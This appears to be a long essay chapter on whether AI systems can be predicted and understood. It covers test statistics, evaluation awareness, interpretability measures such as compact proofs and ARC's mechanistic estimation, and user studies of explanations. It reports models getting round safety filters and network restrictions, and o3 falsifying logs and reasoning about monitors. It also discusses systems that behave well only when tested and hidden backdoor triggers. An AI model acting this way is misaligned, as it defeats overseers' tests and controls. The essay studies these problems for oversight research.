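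Knowing a model's abilities is also not enough to predict how it will use them, so people often describe the model as having a stable character. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has written what it calls a constitution, describing how Claude should behave, and it tests how closely each new model follows it. If the description is accurate, anyone who has read it can predict roughly what Claude will do in an untested situation, much as people predict what their friends will do. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, a document about the model's testing, Anthropic reports a particularly high score for following the constitution. It also reports that, when used inside the company, the model occasionally tried to get round safety filters or network restrictions to finish the user's task. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs the company monitored. The constitution may be a poor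 guide to those cases even if it predicts nearly everything Claude does.

### The stronger chess player

People can sometimes predict what a system will achieve even when they cannot predict any of its actions. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) gives the example of Garry Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster. A weak player cannot predict Kasparov's moves but can predict that he will win. In another example, a friend drives Yudkowsky to the airport through an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky cannot predict any of the turns, but he is confident that they will arrive, and he would be just as confident if they had set out from a different house.

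*Vingean uncertainty*, an article that names the idea after the novelist Vernor Vinge, explains why the moves are unpredictable. Anyone who could predict every move of the chess computer Deep Blue using only their own judgement could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. But someone with a copy of the program could find every move by running it, just as someone with Thompson's table could look the moves up.

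The article also shows what knowing a machine's goal adds to knowing the probabilities of its moves. Suppose you assign a probability to each move Deep Blue might make next, and a second machine, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with exactly those probabilities. You would predict the same probabilities for both machines at every turn, yet you would expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A surprising move by Deep Blue is probably better than it looks, whereas one by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

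One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected that none of this is mysterious. A thermostat set to 20 degrees will keep a room at 20 degrees, although nobody can say when the heating will come on without knowing the weather. The commenter is right, and the example shows that a person can predict the outcome knowing only the system's goal and that the system is good at reaching it. That person can also predict the effects of some interventions, for instance that closing a road will change the driver's route but not his destination. But they cannot predict the steps and have no mechanistic explanation.

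For oversight, the steps often matter as much as the outcome. Passengers want to reach the airport without the driver hitting anybody on the way, and Claude Opus 5 was trying to complete its users' tasks when it tried to get round the restrictions. The prediction also depends on knowing the goal. Everyone knows Kasparov is trying to win, but people have to infer a trained network's goals from what it has done. If they infer the wrong goal, a more capable system will be better at bringing about something they did not expect. An odd-looking step would be a poor warning of this, because a capable system pursuing the right goal will also take such steps.

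### What 10,000 clean tests show

Suppose that testers run a model 10,000 times and never see it fail. If the model fails with probability *p* each time, and the tests are independent of one another, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 10,000 times. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^10,000 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.0003.

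The testers can therefore be fairly confident that the model fails no more than about 3 times in 10,000. At that rate, it would fail about 3,000 times in 10 million uses. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the tests cannot show that. A model that fails once in 10,000 uses has a 37% chance of passing all 10,000 tests, and would fail about 1,000 times in 10 million uses.

After *n* tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*. To rule out a rate above one in 10 million, testers would need about 30 million tests without a failure, unless they can estimate rare failures another way, such as from the network's internal structure. Whether they need that many tests depends on how much harm the failure does, since three thousand wrong drug doses are far worse than three thousand misspelt street names.

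The calculation assumes that testers draw the tests independently and at random from the cases the model will meet in use. If testers make their 10,000 tests by rewording 100 scenarios, and the model responds the same way to every version of a scenario, they effectively have only 100 tests and the bound rises to about 3%.

Making the tests resemble actual use is harder. Suppose that one loan application in a million names Marigold Holdings. If the auditor draws 10,000 applications at random, there is about a 1% chance that any will name it. She will probably see no wrongful approvals, and she'll be right to conclude that the network makes them on fewer than 3 in 10,000 random applications. But someone who knows about the trigger and wants to cheat the bank can name Marigold Holdings as their employer and make the network fail every time.

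### New situations and recognisable tests

Tests can also differ from real use without anyone intending to cheat. The adding networks would have passed any number of tests on five-digit sums, but those results would not have shown whether the networks could add six-digit numbers. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for its leading model, released in September 2026. Six days later, it added a caution that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

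Testers can add six-digit sums to the tests if they think of them. A harder problem arises if the model can distinguish a test from real use, because it may then behave differently in the two. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. It can affect alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend, often in a staged situation that gives it a reason not to. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes wrote remarks such as "This looks like a test of alignment", and that this affected how often it misbehaved.

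*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) traces where o3's remarks about being tested came from, using a part of its training that rewarded it for solving problems and came before any safety training. Over that period, the share of alignment-test runs in which the model wrote that it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although its training included no alignment tests. In tests of ability, the share stayed at zero.

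The model also wrote more about how someone might grade, reward or monitor it, which Schoen and Nitishinskaya call metagaming. In one test, it had instructions not to use code. It considered using code anyway, reasoned that people monitoring the conversation would see this, and decided to obey. A model can reason like this without deciding whether it is being tested. A model that obeys for this reason may stop obeying when it concludes that nobody is watching.

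Noticing a test does not always make a model behave well. In several of these tests, o3 wrote more and more about grading while misbehaving about as often as before. Anthropic's 2026 system cards also report mostly modest effects on behaviour. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing that model's internal signs of evaluation awareness led to "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior", mainly cooperation with misuse and harmful instructions. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 tends to reason about how its outputs will be graded, again with modest effects on behaviour. Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models, and Anthropic found that the model's internal activity largely distinguishes tests from real use.

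A model may respond to signs of a test without mentioning them. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, researchers found signs in Claude Mythos Preview's internal numbers that it was considering whether it was in a test. Counting the model's written remarks about tests would miss any of these cases where it made none.

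The results for GPT-6 Astra are less reassuring. The news site Transformer reports that the model wrote about being in a test much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, which tested Astra before its release, concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". OpenAI considers Astra better aligned than Sol, partly because a simulation of more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks produced about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Real tasks are better evidence than invented emergencies because they are more like actual use, but OpenAI acknowledges that evaluation awareness limits what its tests can show.

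### Two systems that pass the same tests

Suppose that system A has the aims its developers wanted. System B has different aims but behaves well whenever it might be in a test. Both pass every test, so the results don't show which of them the developers have. Philosophers call this underdetermination: the evidence fits more than one hypothesis. Bayes's rule makes the point exact:

P(A | pass) / P(B | pass) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(pass | A) / P(pass | B)].

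If both systems are certain to pass, the last ratio is 1, and passing doesn't change the odds between A and B. A million more tests of the same kind wouldn't change them either. This can happen even if B's aims are observable. Systems with different aims will act differently in some situation, but the tests haven't included it.

Physicists make progress even though any finite set of observations fits many theories. Testing a model raises a further problem, because B behaves well in tests because they are tests, whereas electrons do not behave differently when they are tested. B may still be detectable if it sometimes mistakes a test for real use and misbehaves. If it does so once in every thousand tests on average, its chance of passing 10,000 tests is about 1 in 22,000, so passing them all is strong evidence for A. If it does so only once in 100,000 tests, it has about a 90% chance of passing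 all 10,000, and passing them is almost no evidence. How strong the underdetermination argument is therefore depends on how well a model can recognise tests and on how likely B was to begin with.

In one of Schoen and Nitishinskaya's tests, the model has to record measurements that exceed a permitted limit, and it can avoid a penalty by falsifying the log. Late in the problem-solving training, o3 misbehaved in 95.2% of runs and showed metagaming in 54.9%. By the time OpenAI released it, those rates had fallen to 0.7% and 2.7%. The model may have learned to act well for the right reasons, or it may have learned not to write about the grading. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they are still working on a way to tell which.

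More training does not obviously help. If developers catch a model misbehaving and train it on that case, they equally reward a system that has acquired better aims and one that has got better at guessing what they check. An observer cannot tell the two apart by taking the intentional stance either. Dennett observes that when a prediction about somebody fails, people first revise their view of what he knew or wanted, and doubt his rationality only later. An observer can make similar revisions to fit either system's aims to the same record of good behaviour.

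### Trusting people on their behaviour

People trust surgeons, pilots and bank clerks without examining their brains, even though any of them could be pretending to be trustworthy. If good behaviour is enough to trust a person, it may seem unreasonable to ask for more from an AI system.

People can reasonably rely on a system whose mechanism nobody can explain when mistakes do little harm, somebody checks the output, and the system has a long record in the same kind of work. For example, a company that uses a model to translate letters, and has a bilingual employee read them before they go out, doesn't need to know how the model translates.

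But people rely on more than behaviour when they decide whether to trust each other. They know from their own minds and long experience of others what human beings tend to want, and how people who have been honest for twenty years usually act under pressure. This gives them good reason to think a colleague is more like A than B before they have seen him do anything. Nobody has comparable experience of a new AI model, and its predecessors may be a poor guide if the developers have changed the training.

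People also recognise tests, and most drive more carefully with an examiner in the car. Societies therefore use police, insurers and courts to give people reasons to drive carefully after they pass the driving test. It is unclear what would deter an AI model in the same way, and monitoring will also be less effective if the model can tell when nobody is monitoring it.

The comparison is weakest for systems that make very many decisions. A loan officer who decides 20 applications a day handles about 5,000 a year, so a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 means one or two bad decisions a year. At the same rate, a network that decides 10 million applications will make about 3,000. Loan officers also have different weaknesses, so a fraudster who has found one corrupt officer may not get far with the next, whereas every copy of the loan network has the Marigold trigger.

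In other respects, a model is easier to test than a person. Testers can put a model through 10,000 working days, erasing its memory of each one before the next, and can change one detail to see whether it matters. An employer can't do this with a job candidate, who would remember the earlier tests and notice the change. In one of their tests, Schoen and Nitishinskaya told the model that a high score would block its release, and in another version that a low score would. Over the course of training, the model's reasoning about evaluation increased only in the first version, where it had something to gain by doing badly.

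## Mathematical definitions that let understanding be scored

The philosophers' tests depend on which questions an examiner thinks to ask, and the auditor could pass most of them without finding the Marigold trigger. Some researchers have therefore tried to replace "understanding" with a quantity: how short a description is, how much an explanation lets people prove, or how accurately it lets a program estimate what a network will do. A score lets two laboratories tell which of their rival explanations of a network is better, and lets a research group measure its progress. But people can often raise a score without getting what they wanted from it.

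### Compression

People who understand something can usually describe it briefly. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) centres its account of understanding on this idea. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a comparable set of rules for Go, although people have long written instruction books about it.

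A neural network can be described briefly before training but apparently not afterwards. The code that defines and trains an image-recognition network takes fewer than 100 lines, and students learn to understand it in an ordinary course. Training then produces millions of weights, and nobody can explain how these distinguish a cat from a dog except by pointing to the weights themselves. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that, for the moment, people understand networks best through the recipe, meaning the architecture, the learning rule and the measure of error.

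Lillicrap and Kording suspect that the trained network is hard to compress because the world is. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them, and that there is a red one in a famous song, and no shorter rule generates these facts. In 2019, researchers could not readily shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people could not read the shrunken networks either. Lillicrap and Kording allow that somebody may yet find a language in which a trained network has a short description.

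The standard mathematical measure of compression is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. A million zeros have a very short program, whereas a million random digits need a program about as long as the digits themselves. AlphaZero is a network that learned to play Go and other board games superbly by playing against itself, with no outside examples. Michael Winer points out in the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are in principle enough to regenerate its weights completely. By this measure, AlphaZero has a short description, even though Go is Lillicrap and Kording's main example of something without one.

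The two claims are compatible. AlphaZero's recipe is short, but getting a single good move from it takes a vast amount of computation. Lillicrap and Kording want a short description that would let people build the network without training it. A useful score would therefore have to count both a description's length and the time it takes to run.

Most networks also learn from outside data, so their recipe is incomplete without it. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) asks whether an account of how vision works must include all of ImageNet. This is the auditor's main problem with relying on the recipe. The bank's training code may be short, readable and harmless, because whoever planted the trigger put it in the data, among a very large number of ordinary loan records.

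A shorter description is not always a better one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) note in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that compressing a file into a zip archive doesn't obviously help anybody understand it. Conversely, nobody can compress random digits, yet "they are random" covers everything worth knowing about them.

### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) score an explanation by what people can prove with it in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. For each network, they tried to prove that its accuracy over all possible inputs is at least some figure *b*. On their account, a better explanation allows a shorter and tighter proof. They measure a proof's length by how much arithmetic a computer must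 do to complete it, and a proof is tighter when *b* is closer to the true accuracy.

A person who understands nothing about the network can still get a perfectly tight bound on its accuracy by running it on all 64⁴ inputs, or about 16.8 million. Anyone can also prove, with no work, that the accuracy is at least zero. To prove a useful bound without running every input, the researchers had to work out the mechanism. Each network has a single attention head, a component that sets how much each number in the input counts. It gives each number n roughly 3.4 times as much attention as n − 1, so the largest usually dominates, and it then copies what it attends to into the output.

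The researchers used parts of this explanation to reduce the number of cases they had to check, and their shorter proofs rely on more of it. For example, they proved that a network of this design must get an input right if it also gets right certain simpler inputs that contain at most three different numbers. The number of cases is then on the order of 64³ instead of 64⁴.

| Proof | Operations needed | Accuracy proved (average of 151 networks) |
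|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The third is sixteen times shorter again, and its guarantee is another 25 points lower. The networks are just as accurate in the last row as in the first. The guaranteed accuracy falls because a proof has to hold in every case, so the researchers must assume that everything their explanation leaves out does as much damage as it possibly could.

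This makes the bound a fair test of whether an explanation is true of the network. Gross and colleagues found that, among proofs of similar length, bounds were tighter for networks whose attention was closer to the simple pattern. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to grade any causal explanation for accuracy and simplicity together, no matter how people found it.

Assuming the worst is also the method's main weakness. Suppose an explanation omits 100 small effects, each of which moves the output up or down by 0.01. If the effects are unrelated, they mostly cancel and typically move the output by about 0.1 in total. A proof has to cover the case where all 100 push the same way, which would move it by 1. When Gross and colleagues simplified three matrices separately and allowed for the worst combination of errors, their limit on the total error was orders of magnitude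 larger than the actual error, which made the proof worthless. They suspect there is often no short reason why such errors cancel. In a large model, the errors could build up over many more layers.

Even a tight bound on accuracy may not measure what matters. An accuracy of 99.92% on 16.8 million inputs leaves more than 13,000 mistakes, and the figure doesn't show what they have in common. The method also works for other measures, but somebody has to define them mathematically, which is easy for "the largest of four numbers" and very hard for "harmful advice".

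### The matching sampling principle

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case proofs with estimates that are right in the typical case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, has made this its main project. In *Competing with sampling*, Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025) judge such estimates by comparing them with ordinary testing, which estimates a network's average output by running it on *N* random inputs and averaging the results. If the true average is *μ* and the outputs have variance *σ*² (their average squared distance from *μ*), the test estimate's squared error averages *σ*²/*N*.

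The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that a program can do equally well by using the network's structure. The program, *G*, receives the weights and an explanation that is at most some fixed multiple of the weights in length. In about the time it takes to run the network *N* times, *G* should produce an estimate that satisfies

(*G* − *μ*)² ≤ *σ*² / *N*.

There is an easy way to cheat. The explanation could consist of the number *μ*, and *G* could simply copy it out. *Competing with sampling* therefore gives the network a second input *c*, called the context, and requires *G* to estimate the average output for whichever context it receives. For the loan network, *c* might be the employer, with everything else on the application varying at random. The requirement becomes

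average over *c* of (*G*(*c*) − *μ*(*c*))² ≤ average over *c* of *σ*²(*c*) / *N*.

An explanation of limited length cannot list the answers for an enormous number of contexts, so it has to contain something more general about how the network works.

However, because the requirement averages error over contexts, *G* can meet it and still be completely wrong in a rare context. Suppose Marigold Holdings is one of a million equally likely employers, and *G* is right about all the others but completely wrong about Marigold. That mistake adds only one millionth to the average squared error. If the variance of the loan decisions is 0.2, *G* would still meet the requirement for any *N* up to 200,000.

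*G* must also be "mechanistic", a word ARC says it cannot formally define. Roughly, *G* must deduce its estimate from how the network works, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose that a network has about a million possible inputs, and that the explanation gives no reason to expect an average output other than 0. *G* then runs the network on 100 inputs, and every output is 1. *G* must estimate an average of about 0.0001, because it can count only those 100 ones, whereas someone relying on sampling would conclude that the average is close to 1. If the network does always output 1, ARC expects that there is a short explanation of why, but *G* may not estimate 1 without that explanation.

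This seemingly perverse rule guards against cases like system B from the previous section, which behaves well whenever it might be in a test. Under *G*, a clean test is evidence about that one input only, so B's clean record is not evidence about how it behaves on other inputs.

Winer's restatement of June 2026 is more modest in one respect. It claims that for any type of network and any degree of precision, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling on average over *random* networks of that type. For a trained network, the estimator would also need advice about the structure that training created. Winer wants to collect this advice during training because inspecting the weights afterwards would be hopeless if somebody had scrambled them thoroughly enough. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that nobody who studies the finished code, in any feasible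 amount of time, can learn more than what it outputs for each input.

### An example with two rare conditions

Estimating from structure would be most useful for rare disasters, which testers are likely to miss. Neyman and colleagues illustrate this with three independent conditions that each hold one time in a million. Two conditions are enough to show why the method is attractive and why it is difficult.

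Suppose that a model recommends drug doses, and that it recommends a lethal one only when the patient takes a certain rare heart drug *and* the notes give the patient's weight in pounds. Each condition holds for 1 input in 30,000. If the two are independent, both hold for

1/30,000 × 1/30,000 = 1/900,000,000

of inputs. Testers who run a million random inputs have only about a 1 in 900 chance of seeing a single lethal dose. The same million inputs will, however, include about 33 patients on the drug and about 33 with their weight in pounds, which is enough to estimate each rate to within 20% or so. Someone who knew that the harm needs both conditions, and that they are independent, could therefore make a decent estimate of its rate from tests in which no harm occurred.

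If the conditions are correlated, multiplying the rates gives the wrong answer. For example, doctors might mostly prescribe the drug in a region where some hospitals record weight in pounds, so that 1 in 100 patients on the drug has notes in pounds. The model would then recommend a lethal dose for 1 input in 3 million, 300 times the earlier rate. A million tests would still have a 72% chance of finding no lethal doses, so a clean result would barely help distinguish this case from the one where the conditions are independent. If the conditions always occurred together, the rate would be 1 in 30,000, and the testers would see about 33 lethal doses.

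The correlation can also arise inside the network. The neuron that responds to the drug and the neuron that responds to pounds may both depend on the same earlier neuron, so a garbled note that activates it could set off both without mentioning the drug or pounds. To get the rate right, the estimator needs an explanation that includes the hospitals and the shared neuron, because they are why the conditions coincide.

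Winer would treat these two sources of correlation differently. He would let the estimator learn from samples how often hospitals record weight in pounds, because that can't be deduced from the network and nobody has optimised the hospitals to fool the testers. But training has optimised the network to produce outputs that look good to people, so he would not let the estimator generalise from samples of the behaviour of the network or any part of it.

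### Results for random and trained networks

ARC has got the method to work on networks with random weights. A single neuron shows the idea. Suppose that it has two independent inputs, each drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and that its weights are 3 and 4. It outputs the weighted sum, or zero if the sum is negative. The sum also follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5, and a standard formula gives the neuron's average output:

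5 / √(2π) ≈ 1.99.

This takes one line of arithmetic, without running the neuron. Getting the typical error down to 0.01 by testing random inputs would take about 85,000 of them.

The calculation is harder with several layers, because the first layer's outputs depend on one another and don't follow a bell curve. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) therefore compute a set of statistics, called cumulants, for each layer from those of the layer before. These include each neuron's mean and variance, the covariance of each pair and, for more precision, measures of how three or four neurons vary together.

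In networks 256 neurons wide, the best versions of the method outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers (layers between the input and the output) and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the versions that used the most statistics did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues also prove, for a mathematically convenient class of networks, that their method beats sampling at any fixed depth if the network is wide enough and the required precision high enough. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC's summary of the work, acknowledges that sampling often had a shorter running time because nobody had tuned the new code to the hardware.

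The method did especially well on rare events. The researchers used it to estimate how often an output would exceed a high threshold, with about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. Its typical error stayed below 30% for events as rare as 1 in 570,000, and it beat every alternative they tried until the events were nearly 100 times rarer than that. For events that rare, sampling with the same amount of computation is less accurate than guessing a probability of zero.

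However, a random network has learned nothing, so it contains no trigger or hidden aims. ARC's summary compares these results to proving the simplest case in a proof by induction, with the general step still to do. Training can make an intricate pattern among many neurons important, and a method that keeps only simpler statistics will miss it. The pattern that recognises "Marigold Holdings" could easily be one of these.

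Results for trained networks are much more limited. In November 2025, Neyman and colleagues reported substantial progress, but not a full solution, for networks with one very wide hidden layer where only the weights after that layer are trained. According to 4o4-ai's *AlgZoo*, the largest trained network that ARC says it more or less fully understands has 32 weights. In June 2026, Winer wrote that ARC did not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem in which an estimator needs advice about structure, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

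*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises the further difficulty that anyone looking for explanations has limited computing time, and so has to choose which parts of a network's behaviour are worth explaining. It claims that this choice is essential for explaining anything interesting, and that nobody knows how to make it. A later reply argues that a series of estimators, each with its own computing budget, would make the choice unnecessary, but so far this is only a plan.

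### Knowing what the model knows

Paul Christiano had earlier proposed a more demanding standard called ascription universality. A question-answering system, such as a person with AI assistants, meets this standard for a network it studies if it knows everything that anyone could reasonably say the network knows. People can't read a network's beliefs directly, so they have to ascribe them, and the standard covers every reasonable way of doing so.

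Probabilities make the idea more exact. Suppose the question-answering system puts the chance that a burglar is in a bank vault at 10%, while a reasonable reading of the network puts it at 90%. If someone who has the first answer ought to change it on learning the second, then the network contained information that was missing from the system's answer. Nobody would ever have reason to revise a universal system's answers in this way. The definition depends on which readings are reasonable, and people could never check them all, so it describes a goal but would be hard to use as a score.

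ARC's 2021 problem of eliciting latent knowledge is a concrete version of the same concern. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) gives the example of a model trained to predict camera footage to help prevent bank robberies. If a burglar tampers with the camera, the model may predict that everything will look fine, even if its activations contain the information that the footage is no longer accurate. To get at that information, the developers could train a second network, called a reporter, to read the activations and answer the question "Is there a burglar in the vault?"

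The developers have to train the reporter on cases where they think they know the answer. A truthful reporter will do well on these, but so will one that works out what a person watching the footage would believe and gives that as its answer. The two differ only when the person is wrong. If the training data includes any such cases, the developers will have labelled them wrongly, and the training will favour the reporter that imitates the person.

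More careful checking doesn't solve the problem. If the developers send guards to look inside the vault on some nights, an imitator that relies on the footage alone will start to fail. But one that predicts what the guards would conclude will still pass, and it will be wrong whenever a burglar can fool the guards too. The developers also can't rely on choosing the simplest reporter that fits the data, because a truthful one has to translate the model's internal concepts into human ones, and that translation may be more complicated than predicting what a person would say.

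*My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* describes the problem as philosophically sensible but hard to turn into experiments on current models. ARC has since reorganised its work around matching sampling. ARC still hopes eventually to detect when an output looks good for the wrong reason, such as when the footage shows a quiet room because of tampering. Winer says nobody has turned this hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

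### Faithfulness to the network's own steps

An explanation may score well on what people can do with it and still misdescribe how the network works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore define explanatory faithfulness, which concerns the steps between the network's input and output. Let *x*ᵢ be the network's activations at layer *i*, and let *s*ᵢ be the activations somebody would get at that layer by following the explanation. The explanation is faithful in this sense, over a given range of inputs, to the extent that *s*ᵢ is close to *x*ᵢ at each layer. Behavioural faithfulness requires only that the explanation and the network give the same outputs.

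The adding network shows the difference. One person says it gets 62 from 27 + 35 by adding the units, carrying one, and adding the tens. Another says it adds 20 and 30, then 7 and 5, then combines the results. Both explanations give the right output for every sum, so they are equally faithful to the network's behaviour. But they imply different activations in the intermediate layers, which a researcher can examine to check which explanation, if either, is right.

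The definition doesn't specify how to measure closeness, so somebody has to choose a measure before explanations can be scored. The average squared difference between *s*ᵢ and *x*ᵢ, summed over the layers, would be a natural choice. But a complete copy of the weights would then get a perfect score of zero, so the measure also needs to reward brevity. To score an explanation in words, somebody has to decide which activations stand for a phrase like "carry one", and a generous decision can make a poor explanation look faithful. The score also depends on the range of inputs, since an explanation of the loan network can be perfectly faithful over a range that excludes the Marigold trigger.

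### Explanations that no person can follow

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if humans can understand the algorithms that allow networks to generalise to new cases, a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Neyman and colleagues instead expect networks to contain structures "far too complex to allow for a full human understanding". Their explanation could be as large and unreadable as the network, and only the estimator would use it.

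Calling this human understanding of the network would be a stretch. On Hills's account, for instance, a person who understands something can follow an explanation of it and put it in their own words, and here nobody could do either. Compact proofs are different because people can easily grasp that the network attends to the larger numbers and copies them, even though a computer does the two million operations. People would understand ARC's estimator and the reasons for trusting it, much as an engineer can understand a pressure gauge without following the molecules that push on it. They could predict how often the network does something, and could learn the effect of changing a weight by running the estimator again.

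For some oversight claims, that would be enough. A hospital that wants to know whether a model recommends lethal doses more than once in a billion cases needs a reliable number and may not care whether anyone can follow its derivation. But someone still has to define a lethal dose. In Neyman and colleagues' scheme, a second AI system examines the model's outputs and labels the catastrophic ones, and they concede that a smarter model could fool it. The estimator would then accurately estimate how often the second system flags an output, which could be far less often than patients are harmed.

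## Experiments on how well people understand AI systems

A mathematical score can show that an explanation fits a network, but researchers have to test people to find out whether those who read the explanation understand the network. The easiest way is to ask them how well they understand it, and many studies of explainable AI rely on such ratings. But psychologists have known for more than twenty years that people overrate their understanding of how things work.

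### The illusion of explanatory depth

Many people believe they know how a zip works until somebody asks them to explain it. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) named this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and used it to rate how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of these, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, they gave lower ratings than at the start.

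The illusion mainly concerns mechanisms. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, report that adults judge their knowledge of facts, procedures and stories much more accurately than their knowledge of how things work. Someone who tries to name the capital of Mongolia finds out at once whether they can, but they can mistake a vague idea of how a zip works for a complete one until they have to write it down. People may also mistake knowing how to use a device for knowing how its parts work. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that English blurs the two, since someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it, not how it uses radio waves.

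Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, adapted the procedure to explanations of an AI model. They say the illusion also arises because people who can name the main parts of a system often assume they know how the whole system works. Researchers who have correct labels for a network's neurons could easily make the same mistake.

The participants played private lenders on a website. Each saw a table of 16 loan requests and their predicted risks of default. The predictions came from a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees (100 here). The explanations used Shapley values, which assign each of an applicant's features a share of the difference between that applicant's predicted risk and the average. The average predicted risk was 32%. For one applicant, having three or more dependants lowered the predicted risk by 7 percentage points.

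Shapley values always add up to the difference between a prediction and its baseline, but they can hide how features work together. Suppose a model predicts a 20% risk for everybody except self-employed people with bad credit records, for whom it predicts 80%. Using an applicant with neither feature as the baseline, the Shapley method explains an 80% prediction by adding the two features in each possible order and averaging what each one contributes. The first feature added contributes nothing and the second contributes 60 points, so each gets an average of 30. A lender who sees "self-employed: +30" will expect a self-employed applicant with a good record to get 50%, but the model predicts 20%.

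Chromik and colleagues ran the study with 40 people supervised by a moderator and 107 working alone online. Participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7 after each stage. A rating of 4 meant they thought they understood the relative importance of the features.

| Stage just completed | Supervised group | Online group |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at predictions without explanations | not included | 4.33 |
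| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing their own account of the model | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Predicting the model's output in eight questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The online group said they had a fair understanding before seeing any explanation, and only a slightly better one afterward. On the eight questions, the supervised group got 2.85 right on average and the online group 2.66. People who had studied the explanations therefore got about one more question right than they would have by guessing (1.86).

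Writing an account of the model made the supervised participants less confident, as in the original experiments. The online participants barely changed their ratings until they saw their results. Their later drop in confidence is weaker evidence of the illusion, because anyone who gets five questions out of eight wrong has a reason to feel less sure. They also spent less time writing, an average of 6.7 minutes compared with 10.9 for the supervised participants, so they may not have tried hard enough to notice what they couldn't explain. Asking people to explain a system may not be enough to correct their confidence, and it is safer to test them and show them the score.

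Regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to be less extreme the second time, can't easily explain a fall in a whole group's average when nobody chose the group for its high ratings. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* notes that it explains some of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overrate themselves. How much of the effect it explains is disputed.

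### Testing whether people can predict a model

The eight questions tested simulatability, which is how well a person given an explanation can predict the model's outputs on new inputs. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) points out that this kind of test measures how useful an explanation is to somebody, not whether it matches the model's internal process.

A poorly designed test can make a useless explanation look good. LIME, for example, displays the model's predicted probability along with the important features, so a participant asked to predict the model's output for that same case can read off the answer. Participants can also do well without the explanation if the model is usually right, because they can work out the correct answer themselves and assume the model gives the same one.

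Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed their tests to rule out both. They explained some cases and tested people on others, and they chose the test cases so that the model was wrong on half of them. Their first test, called forward simulation, had four steps:

1. Participants studied 16 examples, each with the correct answer and the model's prediction, but no explanation.
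2. They predicted the model's output on 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back at the examples.
3. They returned to the same 16 examples, this time with explanations.
4. They predicted the model's output on the same new inputs again.

The change between the second step and the fourth is the estimated effect of the explanations. Participants also saw the examples a second time, which might have helped by itself, so the method could somewhat overestimate this effect.

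The second test, counterfactual simulation, comes closer to Woodward's what-if questions. Participants saw an input, the correct answer, the model's prediction and an altered version of the input, and had to say what the model would predict for the altered version. They then did this again, also seeing an explanation of the original prediction. Half of the alterations changed the model's prediction.

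Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 predictions from 32 students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One model judged whether an excerpt from a film review was positive, and the other used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Besides LIME, the explanations included Anchor, which gives a rule that nearly guarantees the prediction, and a prototype method, which shows a known case that the model treats as similar. Another method showed a series of edits that would change the prediction, and a fifth combined the other four.

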